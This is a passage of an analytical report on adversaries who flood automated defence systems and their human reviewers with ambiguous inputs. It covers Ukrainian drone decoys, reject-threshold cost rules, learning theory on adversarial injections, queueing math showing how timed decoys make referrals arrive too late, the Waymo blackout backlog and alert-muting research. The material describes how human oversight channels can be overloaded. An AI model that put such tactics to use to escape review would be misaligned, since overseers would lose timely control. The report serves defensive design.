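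Ukraine also uses decoys. In *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them*, Ukrainian sources told Euromaidan Press that their decoys make Russian launchers fire, and that armed drones fly past while the launchers reload. An enemy can cause this pause in the defence on purpose, but it happens because the launcher is empty, and the remedy is more launchers. Changing an abstention threshold would help only if it led the defenders to fire less often.

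Decoy launchers have protected real ones on the ground. Lieutenant Colonel Trevor Alexander and Captain Christopher Burlison, two American officers attached to the command that supports Ukraine, wrote in a report for the Modern War Institute that Ukrainian air-defence units often control their own decoys at brigade level or below. They wrote that these methods have enabled Patriot units "to survive for more than three years" under constant threat (quoted in Stars and Stripes, 2026). They also argue that weapons with automatic target recognition increase the need for good-enough decoys that commanders can buy in quantity. Such decoys are an integrity attack, because they succeed when the enemy confidently attacks the wrong object. Missiles that abstained whenever they were unsure whether a launcher was real would waste fewer warheads on decoys, but they would also spare some real launchers.

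### The claim about automated classifiers

Maurin (2026) argues in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that decoys will paralyse automated systems, drawing on service in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. On 5 January 2025, Maurin pretended over the radio to be in a trench when it was unclear which side held it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out to check the trench. The call had revealed that Russian forces held the position and were listening to Ukrainian radio.

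Maurin proposes to do the same to machines, by aiming deception at the whole chain of sensing, classification and decision, and at the speed at which it produces decisions. A successful decoy gives the enemy a false picture, but even a failed one may use up analysts' attention or the classifier's capacity before the enemy rejects it. Using up capacity this way comes close to denial of service by ambiguity, although a decoy can consume processing time without causing an abstention.

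Maurin has evidence only for the human half of this argument. Maurin calls the idea that decoys would disrupt classifying software "my proposal, not an observed result", and adds that people still run some targeting chains. Maurin also says the effect might fade. A false signature may work when a system first encounters it, but a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as false. The enemy then needs a new signature, and the outcome depends on how quickly each side can update.

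Maurin founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys that imitate the signatures of military units, and would gain if armies believed that decoys defeat automated systems. The admission that the effect is unproven goes against that interest, so it is more credible than the proposal itself. It also fits the evidence from Ukraine, where decoys have mainly been shown to use up ammunition.

The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* describes a hypothetical case in which a targeting system is deceived. A convoy moves in an evacuation pattern and sends digital signatures that match a registry of protected vehicles. The targeting system recommends against attacking, the weapon platform withholds fire, and minutes later the convoy launches loitering munitions. The system is confident and wrong, so lowering the abstention threshold would not necessarily catch the error.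 But an abstaining system could also let the convoy launch its munitions if its fallback was to hold fire until someone answered.

### Jamming and the lost link

There is a stronger case that jamming has stopped systems from acting. Many civilian quadcopters hover, land or fly back to where they took off when they lose their radio link, depending on their settings. An enemy who jams the link chooses when this happens and ends the mission without hitting the aircraft. The return flight usually needs satellite navigation, which an enemy can also jam.

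The clearest account of paralysis in Ukraine concerns human operators. sUAS News' *How Ukraine Hacked Air Defense* (2026) describes the air-defence network of early 2022 as a pyramid that sent radar data up to a command centre and orders back down. Russian jamming and the number of incoming threats overwhelmed it, and "Units sat waiting for radio calls that never came." In this report's terms, the units referred every decision, the referral channel failed, and their fallback was to wait. Captains and majors then began to decide for themselves, using radar feeds, flight-tracking apps and messages from volunteers. Later, crews could see targets through a nearby drone's camera, and reaction times fell from minutes to seconds. The article's description of how the failure works is plausible, but it is an opinion piece that names no unit and ends with a link to a drone manufacturer, so it is weak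 evidence for how widespread the paralysis was.

Cutting a communications link can also reduce an attacker's effectiveness. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), a German political foundation, reported that blocking the Russian army's access to Starlink, the satellite internet service, made its drone attacks near the front 20% to 40% less effective. The figure does not separate drones that aborted from those that missed or never took off, so it does not show how often losing the link forced drones to abstain.

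Both sides have since tried to make the link harder to break or less necessary. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which The War Zone's *New Russian Drone Made Completely Of Chinese Components* describes as impervious to jamming. Russia has obtained cables of up to 50 km. Other drones pass signals to one another through a mesh network. Shaheds carry 16-element antennas that help them keep their satellite navigation under jamming, and Anokhin counts these among the reasons more of them hit their targets in 2025. Welsch reports that the jet-powered Geran-4 can keep tracking its target on its own if it loses contact with its operator during the final approach.

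These remedies affect human control differently. A fibre-optic cable keeps the operator in contact, so a drone can still refer a doubtful case and get an answer. On-board guidance removes the need for an answer, so an enemy can no longer stop the drone by breaking the link. Jamming therefore often serves as an argument for giving machines wider authority, but the operator cannot call the drone off once the link is broken. A drone with on-board guidance can still abstain if its classifier is in doubt, so the enemy may return to smoke and decoys once jamming stops working.

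### Alarms that people stop answering

Repeated alarms can stop a defence without affecting any sensor. During the first weekend of November 2024, the Kyiv region spent 20 hours under air alert, Associated Press reported, at a time when more than half of the drones were decoys. By mid-2026, according to Frontliner, few civilians responded to alerts triggered by Shahed swarms. The article includes no survey to support this and does not separate the effect of decoys from that of nearly four years of real attacks. The effect of repeated alerts is still plausible, because an alert covers a whole region, most people in it are never near a hit, and each uneventful alert makes the next one less persuasive.

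An intruder at a guarded site could aim for the same result by setting off a motion sensor night after night until the guards stopped checking. The sensor would still report every movement correctly, but the guards would in effect have raised their own threshold for responding, and this change would not appear in the sensor's settings. Civilians under bombardment are an imperfect guide to how guards would behave, because guards are paid to respond and their supervisors can check whether they do. But guards also know how many of their past alarms were false, and the intruder controls that number.

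### Warheads that look like decoys

Ballistic-missile defence faces a harder version of the same problem. A light balloon and a heavy warhead released together above the atmosphere follow practically the same path, because there is almost no air to slow them. The defender can't tell them apart by speed, as a radar operator can with a drifting balloon near the ground. Sensors may still detect differences in temperature, shape or spin, but the attacker can try to remove those too.

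An attacker can enclose a warhead in a balloon and release it among empty balloons, so that the warhead looks like the decoys. Engineers call this anti-simulation, and it is easier than building decoys that exactly copy a warhead. If each balloon has a slightly different shape and temperature, the defender has no standard appearance to search for, and a classifier trained on bare warheads has no training examples that resemble any of the balloons.

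Waiting until the objects re-enter the atmosphere would help, since air slows the light balloons much more than the warhead. But by then the warhead is close to its target and the defender has little time to fire. A defender who intercepts earlier, in space, must decide while the objects still look alike. Holding fire on doubtful objects could let a nuclear warhead through, and referring them to an operator doesn't help if the operator has the same sensor data. The remaining option is to shoot at every object until the interceptors run out.

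The cost ratio is much worse for the defender than it is against drones. A Sting costs about as much as the lowest estimate for a Gerbera, so Ukraine can afford to use one on each decoy. An interceptor that reaches space costs far more than a balloon, and the attacker can add as many balloons as the warhead has room for.

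## Setting the threshold when an enemy chooses the inputs

Referring a balloon to an operator doesn't help a missile-defence crew if the operator has only the same sensor data. At the depot, an operator with a camera can often tell a gull from a quadcopter, so a referral can help, and the defender has to decide how much doubt justifies one. The standard rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, is to refer a case when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the loss from asking. This rule suits a defender whose doubtful cases arise by accident.

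### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile. Engaging a harmless object costs *E*, dismissing a hostile one costs *M*, a referral costs *r*, and a correct decision costs nothing. The expected cost of each choice is then:

- engage: (1 − *p*) × *E*
- dismiss: *p* × *M*
- refer: *r*

Referring a track has a lower expected loss than dismissing it when *r* < *pM*, or *p* > *r*/*M*. It has a lower expected loss than engaging when *r* < (1 − *p*)*E*, or *p* < 1 − *r*/*E*. The system should therefore refer a track when *p* lies between *r*/*M* and 1 − *r*/*E*, dismiss it when *p* is lower and engage it when *p* is higher.

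Chow treated the two errors as equally bad. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out this version, in which an error has a loss of 1, a referral has a loss of *c*, and the system refers whenever *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. The post's threshold of 0.1 is therefore right if a referral is a tenth as bad as either error. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) extends the derivation to errors that are not equally bad.

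Suppose that *E* = 100 and *M* = 50. The band then depends on *r* as follows:

| Cost of a referral (*r*) | Dismiss below | Engage above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 33.3 or more | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The band closes when *r*/*M* equals 1 − *r*/*E*, at *r* = *EM*/(*E* + *M*), or about 33 here. Above that value, referral is never the best option, so the system engages any track with *p* above 0.67 and dismisses the rest.

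Only the ratios between the three costs matter, since doubling all three leaves the cut-offs unchanged. A commander therefore doesn't have to put a price on a life. With *r* = 2, the numbers above amount to a judgement that one wrong engagement is as bad as 50 referrals and one missed attack is as bad as 25.

A flood of doubtful inputs raises *r*, because operators have limited time and every extra case delays the others. Suppose there are ten tracks at *p* = 0.9 and ten at *p* = 0.3. When *r* is 2, the system refers all twenty at a total cost of 40. When *r* is 20, referring them all would cost 400, so under the rule the system engages the ten tracks at 0.9 and dismisses the others. On average, it then attacks one harmless object and lets three hostile drones through, at an expected cost of 250. The enemy can cause these errors without altering any of the twenty tracks, by filling the operators'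 queue with other cases.

A commander can refuse to lower the upper cut-off, and law or policy may forbid lowering it. Keeping it at 0.98 sends the ten tracks at 0.9 to the operators, for a loss of 200, compared with 100 for engaging them. The flood still does damage, but it takes up operators' time instead of harming harmless aircraft.

### An enemy who chooses *p*

Chow's rule needs the true probability, but a classifier only estimates it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule does not give the best balance of errors and referrals when the estimates contain errors. If only nine in ten tracks that score 0.99 are hostile, the system engages them at an expected loss of 10 each, when the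 loss from a referral would have been 2.

The 2018 paper avoids the probabilities by working from the ROC curve, which plots the share of hostile objects that a classifier catches against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It picks two points on the curve, subject to a cap on the share of each class that the system may refer. This would suit a defender who cannot quantify the harm of a referral but knows that an operator can clear 80 an hour. Like the engine monitor's 5% limit, though, the cap holds only for inputs like those used to set it.

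An enemy can also change *p* without touching the classifier. Suppose the radar evidence fits a hostile drone and a bird equally well. Then *p* is the share of hostile drones in the traffic. On a quiet night with one hostile drone per hundred tracks, *p* is 0.01 and the system should dismiss the track. In a raid where a third of the tracks are hostile, the same echo gives *p* = 0.33, and the system should refer it if *r* is 2 or dismiss it if *r* is 20. A classifier trained on quiet nights will still output about 0.01. The enemy decides when the share changes, as Russia does with its decoys.

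The enemy can also shape individual tracks. With *r* = 2, the band runs so high that a hostile drone scoring 0.97 goes to an operator without any alteration, which makes the early stage of a flood easy to produce. Once the flood has pushed *r* to 20 and the band has shrunk, a drone altered to score 0.39 gets through unexamined, although an operator would have looked at it an hour earlier. The availability attack has then made an integrity attack possible. The defender calculates the expected loss from dismissing such a track as 0.39 × 50, or 19.5, but if every track at that score is an altered hostile drone, the actual loss is 50.

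The rule also leaves out what the enemy spends. At $2,000 each, the lowest estimate for a Gerbera, a million dollars buys 500 decoys. If each causes one referral at *r* = 2, the defender loses 1,000, as much as from ten wrong engagements. The defender can reduce that total by lowering the loss from each referral, or by relying on a feature that is expensive to imitate, so that the same million buys fewer decoys.

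### Guarantees that treat forced abstentions as free

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner whose enemy can insert any number of inputs into a stream drawn at random from a fixed source. At the depot, the inputs would be tracks arriving one at a time. The learner labels each track hostile or harmless, or abstains. It then finds out the correct label, but never whether the enemy inserted the track. A wrong label counts as an error on any track, while an abstention counts as an error only on a track the enemy did not insert.

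The learner keeps every rule that fits the labels so far. Suppose the true rule is a speed cut-off somewhere between 20 and 60 metres a second, above which everything is hostile, and ordinary tracks are spread evenly over those speeds. For a track at 40, either answer would leave a wide range of possible cut-offs, so the learner abstains. For a track at 22, "harmless" would leave nearly the whole range and "hostile" would leave only 20 to 22, so it predicts "harmless". If that is wrong, the learner has almost found the cut-off. Each mistake removes a large part of the remaining uncertainty, so the number of mistakes is limited no matter how many tracks the enemy inserts.

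That limit depends on how flexible the possible rules are. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. A speed cut-off has a VC dimension of 1 because it can label any single track either way, but it can't label the slower of two tracks hostile and the faster one harmless. Goel and colleagues proved that, for a VC dimension of *v* and a stream of *T* tracks, total errors grow no faster than *v*² log *T* if the learner knows what ordinary traffic looks like.

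*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improved this to *v* log *T*. For a speed cut-off and 10,000 tracks, the formula gives at most 32 mistakes and, on average, no more than two false abstentions, even if the enemy inserted most of the tracks.

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that when the learner does not know what ordinary traffic looks like, its errors can grow as fast as the square root of *T*, even for rules with a VC dimension of 1. For 10,000 tracks the square root is 100, whereas the natural logarithm is about 9 (both figures leave out constant factors). In the proof, the enemy splits the stream into about √*T* blocks, each with its own kind of input. Only one block is genuine, and the learner cannot tell which. Each time it abstains,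 there is a chance of about 1 in √*T* that the track was ordinary, and guessing carries a similar risk of a mistake.

Blanchard and colleagues then showed how a learner without that knowledge can trade one error for the other. Against an enemy who fixes the insertions in advance, it can limit itself to around 100 mistakes and 100 false abstentions in 10,000 tracks, or to around 10 mistakes and 1,000 false abstentions. No learner can do substantially better on both in the worst case. Almost the same guarantee holds when the learner finds out the truth only about the tracks it labels, which is closer to the situation of a weapon that holds fire and never learns what flew past. A defender who recorded ordinary traffic at a site before the enemy took an interest in it has something close to the stronger guarantee.

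These results do not carry over to a referral channel, because they put no penalty on the abstentions an enemy would force. Suppose the enemy inserts 5,000 of the 10,000 tracks and the post refers them all. Under Goel and colleagues' scoring, these referrals would add no loss. But at 45 seconds each, they would take 62.5 hours of operator time, and at *r* = 2 they would add a loss of 10,000, the same as 100 wrong engagements. Each referral also opens a gap in the defence, because the drone keeps flying while the operator decides.

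Blanchard and colleagues give an example in which abstaining without penalty does make sense. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work early, or it can wait until the answer is known. Waiting on an inserted input loses no time compared with never guessing, because a processor that never guessed would have waited anyway. Waiting is not harmless at the depot, because an incoming drone does its damage if the post waits.

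Goel and colleagues mention adding penalties as a possible extension, but neither 2026 paper penalises forced abstentions. If they did, an enemy able to insert unlimited tracks could run up an unlimited total penalty, so a guarantee that includes these penalties has to assume some limit on what the enemy can insert.

An earlier paper, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021), gives such a guarantee. It counts every abstention, forced or not, as a fixed penalty. In its bound, the total loss is that penalty times the number of inputs the enemy corrupted, plus a term that grows only slowly with the total number of inputs. Suppose the VC dimension is 1, the enemy corrupts 5,000 of 10,000 inputs, and the penalty is 0.02 of a mistake, which matches *r*/*E* in the example. With 95% probability, the total loss is then equivalent to at most about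 133 mistakes, and the corrupted inputs account for 100 of these.

This is an upper limit, and a learner that can classify some of the corrupted inputs will do better. The method also needs 10,000 correctly labelled ordinary examples. It must have the whole batch of new inputs before it decides on any of them, whereas a post has to decide track by track.

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) measures robustness in a similar way. It proves that widening the abstention band always reduces errors under attack and always worsens performance on ordinary inputs. But it counts only wrong decisions as errors under attack, so a system that abstains on everything gets a perfect robustness score. The paper justifies this on the ground that a classifier that abstains has avoided being fooled. A defender who used that score to set a weapon's threshold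 would make the weapon easier to paralyse.

Good decoys break another assumption behind the guarantees of Goel, Blanchard and their colleagues, that one fixed rule labels every input correctly. If a decoy produces the same track as an armed drone, no rule based on the track can label both correctly.

### Choosing a threshold before the enemy moves

A fielded threshold is hard to keep secret, because an enemy can capture a system or watch how it reacts. Game theorists therefore often have the defender choose first and the attacker respond, an arrangement they call a Stackelberg game. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, applied it to a water network whose operators must investigate every alarm from an intrusion detector. An alarm there does the work of a referral. A higher threshold means fewer false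 alarms but a longer delay before the detector notices a real attack. The defender's loss over a day is:

(cost of a false alarm × false alarm rate × 24 hours) + damage from the start of the attack until its detection

The attacker knows the threshold and starts at the hour that does the most damage before detection. That hour depends on water demand. To find the best threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues calculate the damage from the worst starting hour for each possible detection delay, add the cost of false alarms, and choose the delay with the smallest total.

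When each false alarm added 7 units of loss, the best detector took five hours to notice an attack. The attacker's best reply was to start in the tenth hour, which did 91 units of damage. The total loss was 171.3 units, about 80 of which came from investigating roughly 11 false alarms a day. When the loss per false alarm was 8 units, the best detection delay rose to six hours. Chow's rule has a similar effect, since a higher penalty for referrals makes the system less cautious.

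The attacker in this game chooses only when to strike and cannot create false alarms. To model forced abstention, the first term would have to include the alarms an enemy adds on purpose, and their number would depend on the enemy's budget as well as the threshold.

*Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) comes closer, modelling attacks on traffic lights as a game. Hardware failsafes stop an attacker from showing green in two crossing directions, so the attacker cannot cause collisions that way but can still cause congestion. The defender sets the sensitivity of the detectors, the attacker takes over a limited number of junctions, and the defender then reprogrammes the remaining lights. The harm is the congestion both before detection and during the repair, so the best sensitivity depends partly on how well the defender can cope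 afterwards. For a weapon, the equivalent of reprogramming the lights is the fallback. Finding the best strategies is computationally hard, so Laszka and colleagues used a search that finds good ones.

Enemies may increase a detector's uncertainty even when they aren't trying to. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) models an attacker who tries to avoid detection by altering messages on their way to a detector, and who incurs a penalty for altering them. When the detector is designed to account for manipulation, the attacker's best strategy is to make normal and abnormal messages harder to tell apart, which greatly enlarges the detector's region of uncertainty. Such a detector still catches more attacks than one designed as if its inputs were unaltered. At a post with an abstention band, the same strategy would send more cases to the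 operators.

### Random thresholds

An attacker who knows a fixed cut-off can choose its most valuable attack that scores below it. Suppose a fast, direct drone attack is worth 10 to the enemy and scores 0.35 at the post, while a slow attack that imitates a bird is worth 4 and scores 0.03. If the post always dismisses tracks below 0.4, the enemy sends fast drones. If it always uses 0.04, the enemy sends slow ones, but the operators must also check every track between 0.04 and 0.4.

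The post can also choose between the two cut-offs at random, using 0.04 a fraction *q* of the time. If the operators recognise every fast drone referred to them and the enemy loses 2 when it is caught, a fast attack is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 10 − 12*q*, on average. A slow attack is still worth 4, because both cut-offs let it through. Once *q* exceeds one half, the enemy does better with the slow attack. The post then gets the same protection as it would from always using the strict cut-off, but makes the extra referrals only about half the time.

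In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014) tested this idea on ROC curves from a real network intrusion detector, but calculated the attacker's responses instead of observing real attackers. For the detector of password-guessing attacks, the best mix used a lenient threshold 54% of the time and stricter ones otherwise. The calculated attacker used less than half the attack strength it would have used against the best fixed threshold. Across 34 other curves, the mix cut the defender's expected loss by 5% to 20%, with an average of 15%.

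Those savings are for an attacker who knows the mix. When neither side knew the other's choice in advance, the average saving fell to 9%. A defender who randomises in secret may therefore gain less than one whose enemy has worked out the mix.

The strictest thresholds would overload the operator at the depot. In Lisý and colleagues' mix, a threshold used 13.5% of the time flagged almost 80% of harmless events. At the post, that would mean about 320 referrals an hour for an operator who can clear 80. Their model penalises every false alarm equally and sets no limit on how many the staff can handle. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) identifies the neglect of such constraints as a general weakness of this research. A post would have to exclude from its mix any threshold that its operators could not keep up with, even for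 an hour.

Randomising also makes a weapon less predictable to its own side. It would be hard to justify letting a random draw decide whether the system fires on a particular aircraft. It is safer to randomise only the cut-off between dismissing and referring, and to keep the cut-off for engaging fixed.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, examined a similar game without restricting the defender to thresholds on a score. They found that the defender has to randomise, and should set the thresholds on the attacker's potential gain. The attacker's best reply is to imitate only the kinds of normal behaviour that bring the largest gain. At the depot, a track heading for the ammunition store should therefore go to an operator on weaker evidence than an otherwise identical track heading for an empty field. Chow's rule leads to the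 same result if the defender uses a larger *M* for the ammunition store.

None of this does much against an enemy who only wants an abstention. As *r* rises, the band in the cost table narrows around *E*/(*E* + *M*), or 0.67. A decoy that scores 0.67 goes to an operator at any *r* below 33, and under any random mix of the bands in the table. Narrowing the band therefore reduces ordinary referrals but not forced ones aimed at that score. The enemy needs to know the defender's cost ratio to aim this well, which is a reason to keep that ratio as secret as the model. Only better evidence, such as a reading from a second sensor, can move such a track out of the band.

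### What the defender has to know

| Method | What it requires | Why that is hard in war |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | An accurate *p* for the current traffic, and the ratios *r*/*E* and *r*/*M* | The enemy changes the traffic, and *r* rises with the load |
| Fixed threshold chosen in advance (Ghafouri and colleagues) | The false alarm rate and detection delay at each threshold, the cost of a false alarm, and the damage an attack does at each hour | The enemy may want something other than the most damage |
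| Random thresholds (Lisý and colleagues) | The ROC curve, the cost of each error, what each strength of attack is worth to the enemy, what the enemy loses when caught, and how many attackers calculate in this way | Most of these numbers are the enemy's |

The defender's own costs are easier to estimate than the enemy's, but they vary with the target. Shooting down a friendly aircraft is a disaster, while shooting down an unarmed decoy wastes an interceptor. Suppose that the only harmless objects in the sky are decoys, that an interceptor costs $2,500, and that a hit on the depot would do $100,000 of damage. Referral is then worthwhile only if it costs less than about $2,400 a case. If a friendly helicopter might be among the tracks, *E* rises sharply and the band widens again. A defender who knows where friendly aircraft are can therefore use a narrower band in the rest of the sky.

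Estimates of the enemy's costs can be badly wrong. Published prices for a Gerbera differ by a factor of five. In the example of the fast and slow drones, an enemy who loses 10 when caught, instead of 2, would switch to slow attacks once the post used the strict cut-off 30% of the time. But if the true loss was 2, a fast attack would still be worth 6.4 to the enemy at 30%, against 4 for a slow one. The enemy would keep sending fast drones, and the post's extra referrals would catch some of them but do little else. Using the strict cut-off too often takes only some extra operator time, so a defender who is unsure of the enemy's losses should lean towards using it more, as long as the operators can keep up.

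## Keeping the human review channel from being flooded

On a quiet night, the operator at the depot spends only 15 minutes of each hour on referrals. The delay in the queue grows slowly while the operator has time to spare and very quickly as that time runs out, so a commander who judges by quiet nights might overestimate how many decoys the post can handle.

### How a queue fails

Let *λ* be the number of referrals that arrive in an hour and *μ* the number the operator can clear, which is 80 at 45 seconds each. With one operator who takes cases in order of arrival, the mean wait before a case gets any attention is:

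*λ* / (*μ* × (*μ* − *λ*)) hours

The formula assumes that referrals arrive independently and that decision times vary widely around their average. The operator's spare capacity is *μ* − *λ*. At 20 referrals an hour it is 60 decisions an hour, and the mean wait is 20/(80 × 60) of an hour, or 15 seconds. If the enemy adds 50 decoys an hour and the classifier refers them all, spare capacity falls to 10 and the mean wait rises to 315 seconds. With 70 decoys an hour, spare capacity is negative and the queue grows until the flood ends.

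The review post needs to know how often its answers will come too late. A drone first detected at 5 km arrives in 100 seconds and a decision takes 45, so a referral that waits more than 55 seconds is answered too late. If *λ* referrals arrive per hour and the post can decide *μ* per hour, the chance of waiting longer than *t* hours is (*λ*/*μ*) × e^(−(*μ* − *λ*)*t*).

| Decoys added per hour | Total referrals | Operator's time in use | Mean wait | Chance of waiting over 55 seconds |
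|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 25% | 15 seconds | 10% |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 45 seconds | 27% |
| 40 | 60 | 75% | 135 seconds | 55% |
| 50 | 70 | 88% | 315 seconds | 75% |
| 55 | 75 | 94% | 675 seconds | 87% |
| 70 | 90 | All of it | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

The first 20 decoys add half a minute to the mean wait, while going from 50 to 55 adds six minutes. If every decision took exactly 45 seconds, the mean waits would be half as long, but the queue would still keep growing at 80 referrals an hour. The table gives long-run averages, which a queue near capacity takes hours to reach, so a one-hour raid would cause shorter waits. But a real interceptor needs time to reach the drone, so the true limit is less than 55 seconds.

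An enemy who can time the decoys needs far fewer of them. Suppose two decoys reach the edge of radar range a few seconds ahead of an armed drone. They occupy the operator for 90 seconds, so the answer on the armed drone comes after about 135 seconds, when the drone has already hit the depot. The attack adds only three to the post's count for that hour.

Overload also wastes the capacity that remains. At 90 referrals an hour, an operator who always takes the oldest case soon has a backlog of several cases that have each waited more than 55 seconds, and so works without a break but answers almost nothing in time. After three hours about 30 cases would be waiting. Clearing them at the ordinary rate of arrivals would take another half an hour, although the drones involved would have landed long before. Software can easily fix this part of the problem by deleting expired cases.

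The formula assumes that the operator never tires or loses trust in the alerts. Steinberg and Gal warn that if a robot were repeatedly tricked into calling for human help, its operators would learn to ignore the calls. Such an operator clears the queue quickly but gives answers of little value.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis overloaded the company's human review channel on 20 December 2025, with no attacker involved. A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer.

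Waymo (2026) described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing on 30 January. Some lights were out by noon, and for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to run far above their usual volume. Agents took longer to reply, and some cars waiting at dark junctions added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, less than an hour after the surge began, Waymo suspended the service and sped up parking the cars or recalling them to the depot.

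Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the blacked-out area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition, in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

Waymo cautioned that not all of these stops came from dark signals. Some may have come from erratic drivers, congestion from the power cut, or routine events such as yielding behind a stationary vehicle. It also said that it can't be sure the remote help was necessary without an expert review of each stop. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the two-minute stops that the queue caused. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but the filing counts stops, about two per car.

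According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. A second human channel, Waymo's hotline for first responders, also became clogged. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that city staff had called the hotline 31 times and that one caller had spent 53 minutes on hold.

The cars handled most junctions without human help. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days after the outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The small share of cases referred to humans still caused a backlog because they arrived together. The queue formula assumes independent referrals, but a single power cut made hundreds of cars uncertain for the same reason within a few hours. An enemy can exploit this efficiently, since one bank of smoke across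 a valley can raise uncertainty in every camera that overlooks it.

Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, calling the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account supports this. The company had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it first deployed the cars, and by December they no longer suited the size of the fleet. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculated that Waymo may also have sorted and assigned requests badly, as companies in this industry often do, which can cause spiralling delays worse than the shortage of agents would explain. Smith also noticed that some stalled cars were blocking others. A blocked car may ask for help, so this kind of backlog can generate new referrals. Drones waiting in the depot's queue do not add referrals unless the classifier refers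 the same track again after every radar sweep.

Outsiders can't check how close the agents were to their limit, because Waymo has not published how many requests they received or how many agents were on duty that evening. In February, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents normally reply within seconds.

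Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. A Waymo manager told city supervisors that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also said at the hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems.

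### Feints that exhaust the analyst

Research on attacks against human reviewers is thin. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) argues that human oversight gives attackers a new target. The denial-of-service attacks it describes strike the overseers' software and networks, for example by flooding a server with requests. An enemy who feeds the system many doubtful inputs doesn't have to attack either, because the system itself floods the operator with cases to review.

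*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models this kind of flood in a control room where analysts watch for cyberattacks on industrial equipment. The attacker mixes real attacks with feints, which take little effort and serve only to trigger alerts. In one example, the attacker repeatedly tries to log in to a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins trigger so many alerts that nobody properly examines the ones from the temperature sensors.

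Huang and Zhu model an analyst who, unlike the operator in the queue formula, gets distracted. When new alerts arrive during an inspection, the analyst may abandon it to look at one of them. More alerts also cause more stress, which beyond a certain point makes the analyst less efficient. In the simplest version, the analyst switches to every new alert. If alerts arrive at a rate *β* and an inspection takes time *d*, the chance of finishing it before the next alert arrives is e^(−*βd*). At the depot with 70 referrals an hour, *βd* is 0.875, and an operator who did this would finish only 42% of them.

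The product *βd* is the share of the operator's time that referrals take up, and the queue formula depends on it. An enemy can raise it by sending more decoys or by making each one harder to judge. Twenty-five decoys that need 90 seconds each take as much of the operator's time as 50 that need 45.

RADAMS is software that protects the analyst's attention by making some alerts less noticeable, for instance by removing the sound or showing them in a pale colour. Each time the analyst starts an inspection, the software mutes the next one, two or three alerts, or none. It bases this choice on where the current alert came from and how critical it seems, and it learns by trial and error.

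Muting an alert makes the analyst less likely to look at it. In the simple version of the model, if the software hides every second alert, the analyst finishes an inspection with probability (1 + *βd*) × e^(−*βd*), but inspects only half of the alerts. The total number of finished inspections therefore rises only if *βd* is greater than 1, meaning alerts arrive faster than the analyst can deal with them. Hiding every second alert would cut the share finished from 42% to 39% at 70 referrals an hour, but raise it from 17% to 24% at 140 an hour.

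In Huang and Zhu's simulations, which involved no real analysts, the best policy was to mute the next three alerts in all four categories tested. This reduced the expected loss by 16% to 20%, but the benefit vanished against the heaviest floods, when feints were cheap and made up more than 80% of attacks. The model also charges the same $300 for any unfinished alert, whether feint or real attack, apart from the reward the analyst misses by not identifying it. A weapon crew that overlooks an armed drone loses far more than one that overlooks a decoy, so these percentages are a poor guide to what muting would save at the depot.

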